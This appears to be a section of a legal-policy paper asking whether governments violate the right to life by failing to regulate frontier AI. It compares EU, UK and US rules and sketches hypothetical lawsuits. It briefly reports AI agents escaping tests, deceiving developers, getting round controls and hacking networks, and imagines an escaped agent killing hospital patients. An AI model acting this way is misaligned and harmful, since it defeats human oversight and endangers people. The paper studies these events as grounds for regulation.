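On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI systems able to build their successors without human control were bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". He told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that he has also acknowledged that the existing approach may not always be enough.

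His response was mostly diplomatic. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for an agreement among the G20 governments, which Britain will chair in 2027:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers report risks and incidents to governments and the public;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
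- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The middle two are close to what paragraph 90 requires, but Burnham only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a law that would compel them.

The government has nonetheless proposed some compulsory powers. In October it added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and impose sanctions if they refuse (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). The bill could cover a model if an energy company or data centre used it and it counted as a critical supply. This criterion would be better suited to the risk of an attack on a hospital or power station than to the risk that a model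 helps someone make a virus. The bill had not become law by the beginning of December.

Britain could also rely on section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to run their businesses, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to health and safety risks. Inspectors can prohibit activities that risk serious personal injury. On paper, this gives Britain a binding duty on AI companies operating in its territory and a power to stop them. But paragraph 90 calls for rules suited to the special features of the activity, and a general law written for factories contains no thresholds, tests or reporting procedures for AI. Many of the most capable models also come from companies abroad. The Act would be a respectable defence only if inspectors had begun to apply it to AI.

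### The United States

Federal policy on frontier AI relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, though it was somewhat stricter between 2023 and 2025. Druzin and colleagues describe President Biden's executive order as limited to matters such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs, but it also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results and explain how they protected the models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That December, he ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

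On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI safety. The auditors could be useful, but the accord covers only the companies that signed. It is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to the broadcaster NDTV Profit, although Trump called it "morally binding".

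The US federal government also spends little on supervision. Its equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. One would expect the American budget to be larger, since most of the leading developers are American.

US state law does more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. The plan must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. On this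 point California's law is clearer than the EU's. It also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The weakness of the Californian law is that each company writes its own plan. The state can punish a company that ignores its plan, but it can't require a better one or keep a dangerous model off the market. Developers must report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control generally counts as such an incident only if it has hurt or killed someone, with an exception for some models that deceive their developers. An escape like the one in July might therefore go unreported. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state office to oversee them.

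Article 50 of the Covenant extends its provisions to every part of a federal state. The federal government could therefore cite these state laws as part of how the United States meets its duty, especially since most large American developers are in California. That argument would be less convincing if the Justice Department were trying to have the same laws struck down.

The table compares the main measures in late 2026 with what the duty would require.

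| Requirement | EU | United Kingdom | US federal government | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before training or release | None, but companies must notify the Commission of the largest models | None; the Joint Committee proposes it for high-risk systems | None | None |
| Compulsory safety measures | Testing, risk assessment and mitigation | Only general health and safety law | Voluntary accord | Large developers must follow their own published plans |
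| Security of models | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | No specific duty | Voluntary | Plans must cover it |
| Supervisor able to stop the activity | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No specialist regulator; a pending bill would add powers to inspect and test | None dedicated to frontier AI | No power to block a model; the state can seek penalties |
| Public information | Limited | No general duty on developers | Voluntary | Published plans and reports on new models |
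| Finding and correcting faults | Serious incidents reported to the Commission | No duty to report AI incidents | Voluntary audits | Incident reports and protection for employees |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, the first binding treaty on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but it had not entered into force by autumn 2026, according to Mondaq. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Joint Committee wants the British government to set out a timetable for ratifying it.

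Article 16 is the part most relevant to dangerous AI. It requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, including tests before first use where appropriate. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but they are not obliged to adopt one.

The treaty leaves large gaps. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but can choose how to address the risks from other private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The treaty exempts national defence and lets parties exclude national security activities. It also exempts research and development, unless testing might interfere with human rights. Druzin and colleagues criticise it for failing to address existential risk and note that its drafters deliberately kept its principles very general.

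Ratification would therefore help a government only a little, because a state could ratify the treaty and still have no rules on who may train a dangerous model. The treaty also preserves the parties' existing human rights obligations, so a government could not argue that meeting the treaty's modest terms was enough to satisfy Article 2 of the European Convention.

### Discretion, cost and catastrophe

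A government with few AI laws could fairly argue for caution about regulating, but its reasons would justify flexible rules much better than having none. The Court allows a wide margin of appreciation in difficult technical fields, and in *Hardy and Maile* it accepted that a state can approve a hazardous project without complete data. Scientists are still working out how to test AI models, so a compulsory test might miss the real danger while reassuring everybody. Ludlam and colleagues add that companies keep updating AI products after release, which makes any single approval less meaningful, and that one regulator for every sector might lack the specialist knowledge it needs. Despite these difficulties, a government could start by requiring companies to report the results of their own tests.

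Expert disagreement would likewise help a government defend its refusal to ban frontier AI, because a ban is expensive, but it would not help a government defend its failure to ask companies for their evidence.

Others share McGinnis's objection that strict rules would deprive people of AI's benefits. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued that precaution would make AI slower to arrive, more expensive and less useful. They preferred governments to encourage innovation and deal with specific harms as they appear. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis argued that governments should fund research into safe AI instead of regulating the technology heavily, partly because less scrupulous countries would develop AI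 anyway.

Smith cites some evidence that regulation delays model releases. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU. She attributes the British delays to regulatory friction and points out that Britain, which has no general-purpose developer of its own, needs the newest models to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. But the United Kingdom had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or the companies' commercial plans. If the same causes operate in the EU, the AI Act may account for no more than four of the EU's 11 percentage points. Some companies would also welcome more consistent rules. In February 2026 technology executives told the Joint Committee that international regulation was essential for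 the safety of advanced AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

Dealing with harms as they appear, as Castro and McLaughlin prefer, works well when the first harm is small and people can correct the mistake, but badly for a virus that spreads around the world. The threat of lawsuits is also a weak deterrent at that scale, because a company can't pay more compensation than it and its insurers are worth. If liability for ten thousand deaths would already bankrupt a company, it faces much the same financial penalty for risking a million.

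Cass Sunstein proposes a margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. In its most demanding form, set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), regulators choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He does not recommend this for every imaginable disaster, because precautions have costs and sometimes create catastrophic risks of their own. A long ban on AI research, for instance, might prevent the discovery of a vaccine.

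Compulsory testing of AI could be worth its cost even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe only slightly. As a rough illustration, suppose testing costs a country £1 billion a year, including the benefits lost through delay, and its government values preventing one death at £2 million, roughly the figure British transport planners use. Preventing a disaster that would kill a million people is then worth £2 trillion, so testing is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of such a disaster each year by at least one in 2,000. Nobody knows whether it would. But a minister who rejects testing because of its cost is in effect assuming that the reduction would be smaller, and ought to be able to explain why.

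Courts do not apply Sunstein's principle as law, and a human rights judge would ask only whether a measure was reasonable and not disproportionately expensive. By that test, the case for a breach is fairly strong where a government has no compulsory measures. People create frontier AI, so the extra latitude states get over natural hazards does not apply. Governments have heard repeated warnings, some from their own officials. Several of the missing measures would cost little, such as asking a company for test results it already has.

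The case against a government is weaker if it has compulsory rules, but lighter ones than the complainant wanted. The margin of appreciation protects choices such as whether to license models in advance or withdraw them afterwards.

### Whose record is most exposed

Of these governments, those of the EU's member states have the best defence. They can point to compulsory tests, a supervisor that can withdraw a model, and substantial fines. A complainant would do best to challenge the exemption for work inside companies, or to show that the Commission received a serious warning and did nothing.

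The United States has the weakest federal record. It is home to most of the leading AI companies, revoked its only compulsory reporting rule and has tried to discourage the states from regulating. Its president wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. California's law makes the country as a whole look considerably better, but the law gives no supervisor the power to stop the release of a model. Under the Covenant, arguing that a disaster was not imminent would do little to help the government.

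The United Kingdom is harder to assess because it has done more than most states to study the danger but very little to control the companies that create it. According to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the industry association techUK, the autumn 2026 Budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million and set aside £165 million to protect against biological threats involving AI. A court would count this spending in Britain's favour as an effort to assess the risks, but it could also use the institute's findings and the Prime Minister's speech as proof of what the government knew.

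Ümraniye District Council was in a comparable position in 1993. It had done more than the city council to expose the danger, and after the explosion it told the press, "We knew it and were expecting it." The investigators still blamed the two councils equally, because the district council had not used its powers over illegal building. Britain's government has a parliamentary majority and a bill already before Parliament, so it would find it harder than the district council did to say it had tried everything.

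## Who could complain, against which state, and for what

A government with a weak record on AI can be brought before a court or committee only if someone has the right to complain and that body has jurisdiction over the state. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have brought a right-to-life claim against a state over catastrophic AI risk, although complaints to Strasbourg and the UN can stay out of public view for years. The existing lawsuits are against AI companies. The three claims described after those lawsuits are therefore hypothetical, but the laws and official warnings they rely on are real.

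### The lawsuits so far

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair business practices. It quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own products, and lists incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

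American states have sued too. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for his "utter disregard for the risk to human life". In September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sought an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Families have brought narrower cases. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes one that accuses OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old. A Hawaii resident, who wrote Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, asked a federal court to keep the company's products out of the state until it could demonstrate proper safety measures.

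None of these cases depends on a human rights treaty, since such treaties bind states, not companies. A successful case could achieve more than a judgment against a government, because the court could order the developer to stop. But success is doubtful. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post whose author is not a lawyer, reports that several better-informed people were pessimistic about suing developers for endangering the public. A government also can't leave the problem to private lawsuits, because the framework duty requires rules that apply before anyone is harmed.

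### Suing the United Kingdom before a disaster

Suppose a woman in Leeds needs dialysis at a public hospital three times a week, and fears that an AI agent, or criminals using one, will shut down the hospital's computers. Early in 2027, she and an association that campaigns on AI safety sue the UK government for failing to regulate frontier AI. Her illness helps her case, because a cyberattack on the hospital threatens her life more directly than her healthy neighbour's.

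The claimants would start in the High Court under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce Convention rights against British public authorities. Section 6 makes it unlawful for an authority to violate those rights by acting or failing to act, but failing to introduce legislation in Parliament does not count. A judge therefore could not uphold the most obvious complaint, that ministers have never introduced a general AI bill. The claimants would have to argue that ministers had failed to use powers they already had, for example by not checking whether hospitals could withstand an attack.

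A court can also declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, but that is of little use if the problem is a missing Act. In *Burden v. the United Kingdom* (2008), an inheritance tax case, the Strasbourg Court held that applicants need not seek a declaration first, because a declaration does not oblige anyone to change the law. The Court left open the possibility of changing this position if British governments consistently amended the law after declarations. For now, the claimants could take their complaint about missing legislation to Strasbourg fairly soon, but they would have to do so within four months of the final British decision.

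Campaigners have tried something similar over climate change. In 2021 the High Court refused permission for a claim by the charity Plan B Earth and several individuals, largely because the Climate Change Act and the policies under it already provided a framework. The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint the following year because they were not sufficiently affected to be victims. The AI claimants would have a better answer to the objection that a framework already exists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to access models or halt their deployment.

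Victim status would be harder to establish. The association would almost certainly fail, because the Court admits associations as applicants only in climate cases and the Human Rights Act uses the same test. It could still pay for the case, or seek judicial review on grounds that did not involve Convention rights. The patient would need official evidence of the danger, like the safety regulator's report that helped the residents of Milford Haven. In late November a cyberattack forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The National Cyber Security Centre has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But neither statement is about her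 hospital in particular, and a judge could find that she was in no more danger than any other seriously ill person. If she complained about extinction instead, her illness would not help her establish victim status.

Jurisdiction would cause no difficulty, since she lives in the United Kingdom. On the merits, she could cite a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026) to Burnham. According to The Straits Times, the Institute warned in the letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

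The government would reply that it is already acting. 10 Downing Street says that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and has called for a review of every department's cyber defences. The Budget also put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services such as hospitals. These measures are a reasonable defence to a complaint about cyberattacks on hospitals, but a weaker one to a complaint that no regulator can demand access to a dangerous model.

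The claimants would weaken their case by asking for a ban, because whether to ban or regulate a technology is the kind of choice that the margin of appreciation protects. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said this was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs also rarely become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

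If the patient won in the High Court, the judge could declare that ministers had acted unlawfully and order them to reconsider, but could not order them to legislate. The Strasbourg Court could tell the United Kingdom what general measures it needed to take, as it told Italy, but a case there would take years. The Swiss climate case took more than seven, counting from the women's first letter to their government. AI can change a lot in that time, given that in December 2019 the best language models struggled to keep a page of text coherent.

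The only quick remedy would be an interim measure, an urgent order that the Court can make within days and regards as binding. The Court mostly uses these orders to stop deportations. The patient would have to identify an imminent event and something Britain could do about it. She might succeed if the AI Security Institute had found that a particular system could disable dialysis machines and her hospital was about to install it. General alarm about next year's models would not be enough, and an order to Britain could not stop a company from training a model in California.

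### Suing after people have died

Suppose instead that in 2028 an AI agent escapes from a company's test and disables the computers of a hospital in Bristol, and thirty patients die. Eighteen months earlier, government experts had warned ministers that agents could get into hospital networks and had recommended separating life-support equipment from the internet, but ministers did nothing.

The widow of one of the patients would have a much stronger claim than the woman in Leeds. The Court accepts close relatives of the dead as victims, and the deaths happened on British territory. She would normally have a year to sue under the Human Rights Act, and could also claim for negligence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found gaps in British law that leave people harmed by AI without redress. This finding might help her if she went to Strasbourg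 without first trying every possible lawsuit, because applicants only have to use remedies that are available and likely to work.

On the merits, her case resembles the one about Tyrnauz, where officials ignored requests for a few observers who would have cost little. She would have to show that the recommended precaution had a real prospect of saving patients, but not that it would certainly have saved her husband. It would also matter how detailed the warning was. Ministers could hardly have learned that they should disconnect a ventilator from a letter like the one Burnham received, which questions safety techniques in general. Such a letter would better support a complaint, under the framework duty, that nobody had made rules for testing such agents.

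The duty to investigate would apply even if ministers had done everything right. In England a coroner would open an inquest. If the state may have failed to protect the person's life, the inquest must examine the wider circumstances of the death as well as its medical cause. In 2022 a coroner examined the part that technology companies played in the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had harmed herself. He concluded that online material had contributed to her death, and he sent his concerns to the companies and the government. But an inquest cannot decide who is legally liable. An accident on this scale would probably also need a public inquiry and a criminal investigation.

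The investigators would have to find out how the agent escaped, why it could reach the hospital and why ministers ignored the warning. They would need the developer's records, which might be in the United States. In *Güzelyurtlu and Others v. Cyprus and Turkey* (2019), the Court held that Article 2 can require states to help each other investigate a killing. That ruling does not bind the United States, but Britain would still have to ask for the records promptly, before anyone deleted them. If the AI Security Institute had tested the agent and missed the danger, somebody else would have to lead the inquiry.

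Prosecuting officials could be harder than it was in Istanbul. The *Öneryıldız* rule concerns authorities that failed to use their powers, and if Parliament had given nobody any power over AI companies, officials could say they had none to use. That would be perverse, because officials would risk prosecution only if their state had a proper regulator. In Bristol, officials could use this excuse only for the government's dealings with the developer, since ministers do have powers over public hospitals.

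A family in an EU country could not take the European Commission to Strasbourg over its enforcement of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the EU has not joined the Convention. In *Connolly v. 15 Member States of the European Union* (2008), the Court rejected a former Commission official's complaint against EU governments because they had taken no part in the decisions he objected to. A family in Lyon would do better to complain about what the French authorities should have done themselves, such as protecting the hospital. The family could also seek damages from the Commission in the EU's courts, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law.

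The widow could expect a modest sum, since the Strasbourg Court's awards are small and English judges usually follow its approach to damages under the Human Rights Act. Other patients would benefit more from general measures, such as compulsory tests for agents. But all these remedies come after a disaster, and human extinction would leave no relatives to complain and no judges to hear them. The right to life can therefore help against extinction only through action taken beforehand, such as the claim in Leeds, which is much harder to win.

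### A model built in California

Suppose US government testers find that a model being developed in California could help someone make a lethal virus, and the federal government does nothing. A Rotterdam resident who hears about the finding can't complain about the United States to the European Court of Human Rights or the UN Human Rights Committee, because the country has joined neither the Convention nor the Covenant's first Optional Protocol.

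The Dutch government, however, could complain against the United States. When the United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, it declared under Article 41 that it accepts complaints from other states that have made the same declaration. About fifty states have done so, including the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. As far as is publicly known, no state has ever used the procedure.

The Netherlands would first write to the United States, which would have three months to reply. If the two governments had not settled the matter within six months, either could refer it to the Committee. The Committee would meet in private, offer to help them reach a friendly solution, and report within twelve months. If the governments failed to agree, its report would briefly state the facts and attach both sides' arguments, without ruling on whether the United States had violated the right to life.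 With both governments' consent, a five-member commission could then propose a settlement, which either could reject. Article 41 does not mention urgent orders or compensation.

States have occasionally used a similar procedure under the UN convention against racial discrimination. Palestine brought a complaint against Israel in 2018, and the conciliation commission did not report until 2024.

The Committee would also have to consider whether American courts offered a remedy. The Netherlands could argue that they did not. The United States ratified the Covenant on the understanding that people could not enforce its rights directly in American courts, and in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. The United States could respond that the nonprofits' lawsuit in San Francisco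 might still provide a remedy.

The two governments would also disagree about jurisdiction, since the United States rejects the Committee's view of duties to people abroad. The Netherlands' case would be stronger on the merits, because the American government's own testers had identified the danger. Without such a finding, the Netherlands would have to rely mainly on outside experts.

The larger obstacle is political, because European governments depend on the United States for defence and for most of the best AI models. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on AI safety in 2027, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press. A government trying to win Trump's agreement is unlikely to accuse his government of violating the right to life.

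The woman in Rotterdam could herself bring a complaint against the United States only to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. She could petition under the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man without being an American citizen. But the Commission could only make recommendations, and the United States does not regard the Declaration as binding. In 2006 the Commission declined to process a petition from Inuit people about American greenhouse gas emissions because it could not tell from the information provided whether there might have been a violation. The Inter-American Court has since taken a broad view of cross-border environmental harm, which would help her, but the Commission would have to apply that view to AI and to someone in Europe.

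She would probably do better to sue the Netherlands, which undoubtedly has jurisdiction over her. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes most developers of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is true of their laboratories, but European authorities can set conditions for selling a model in their countries and prepare hospitals for an epidemic. They would have much less control if the company published the model's weights. A claim against her own government could reduce the danger to her but would not stop the company from developing the model.

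### Periodic reviews and advisory opinions

Some procedures do not require a victim. The UN Human Rights Committee reviews each party's record about every eight years, and any organisation can send it evidence. An organisation could ask it to question the United States about AI testing. But the Committee last reviewed the United States in October 2023 and the United Kingdom in March 2024, so on that timetable neither is due again until the early 2030s. Governments also question one another in the UN's Universal Periodic Review, roughly every five years. The United States did not attend its review scheduled for November 2025. Both procedures end in recommendations that a government can ignore, although a clear statement from the Committee that Article 6 requires AI testing would help later complainants.

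An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would carry more weight. The UN General Assembly can request one on any legal question, and no single state can veto the request. Students in the Pacific began campaigning for the climate opinion in 2019, the Assembly requested it in March 2023, and the Court delivered it more than two years later. The Assembly could likewise ask what states must do to stop AI developed on their territory from killing people elsewhere. The judges could base part of their answer on the duties that states owe one another, which would avoid some of the dispute about jurisdiction under the Covenant.

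The International Court of Justice might disappoint those who ask it for an advisory opinion on AI by saying that states must exercise due diligence but leaving open whether any system is too dangerous to build. It left a similar question open in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its own survival was at stake. On climate, the Court could rely on a broad scientific consensus, which does not exist for AI.

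The Strasbourg Court has narrower advisory powers. The Committee of Ministers can ask it for advisory opinions, but not about the content or scope of Convention rights. Under Protocol No. 16, the highest courts of states that have ratified it can ask about those rights in a case pending before them. The United Kingdom has not ratified the protocol.

### Whether suing would help

A claim can be useful even if it fails. In judicial review, ministers have a duty to be candid with the court, so they would have to explain what they knew about AI and why they had not acted. A victory would help ministers who want legislation but have reluctant colleagues. Druzin and colleagues argue that if international law already obliges states to regulate AI, the basic legal framework for dealing with the threat is in place. This is optimistic, since illegal dumping near Naples continued after the residents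 had won their case, but campaigners would not have to wait for a new treaty.

A badly chosen case could do lasting damage to later claims. When the six young people from Portugal lost their argument about jurisdiction, they made it harder for anyone else in Europe to bring a similar complaint. If an early claimant asked judges to treat human extinction as imminent, the judges might rule that the dangers of AI are too speculative, and governments would cite that ruling long after the evidence had improved.

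Claimants also risk their own money, since the loser in an English court usually pays the winner's costs. Court rules normally limit an individual's liability to £5,000 in an environmental case, but a claim about AI would not qualify, so the patient in Leeds would have to ask for a special order limiting costs. A claim could also backfire politically. Britain's Conservative Party has promised to leave the Convention, and it would gain another argument for leaving if the Strasbourg court told Parliament how to regulate a promising industry. American politicians could dismiss a European complaint as foreign interference.

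These risks are a good reason to ask for modest remedies. A patient who asked for regulators to see companies' test results and for her hospital to have better defences could rely on evidence from the government's own advisers. She might still lose on victim status, but the judges would have little reason to say anything damaging about AI risk in general. They would have more reason to do so if she demanded a ban on superintelligence.

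An association that can't sue could still write to ministers. Specific, dated warnings helped decide the cases about Istanbul, Tyrnauz and Vladivostok. A letter describing a weakness in hospital networks and proposing a remedy would cost almost nothing. Ministers might act on it. If they didn't and patients later died, the relatives could use the letter to prove what the government had known.
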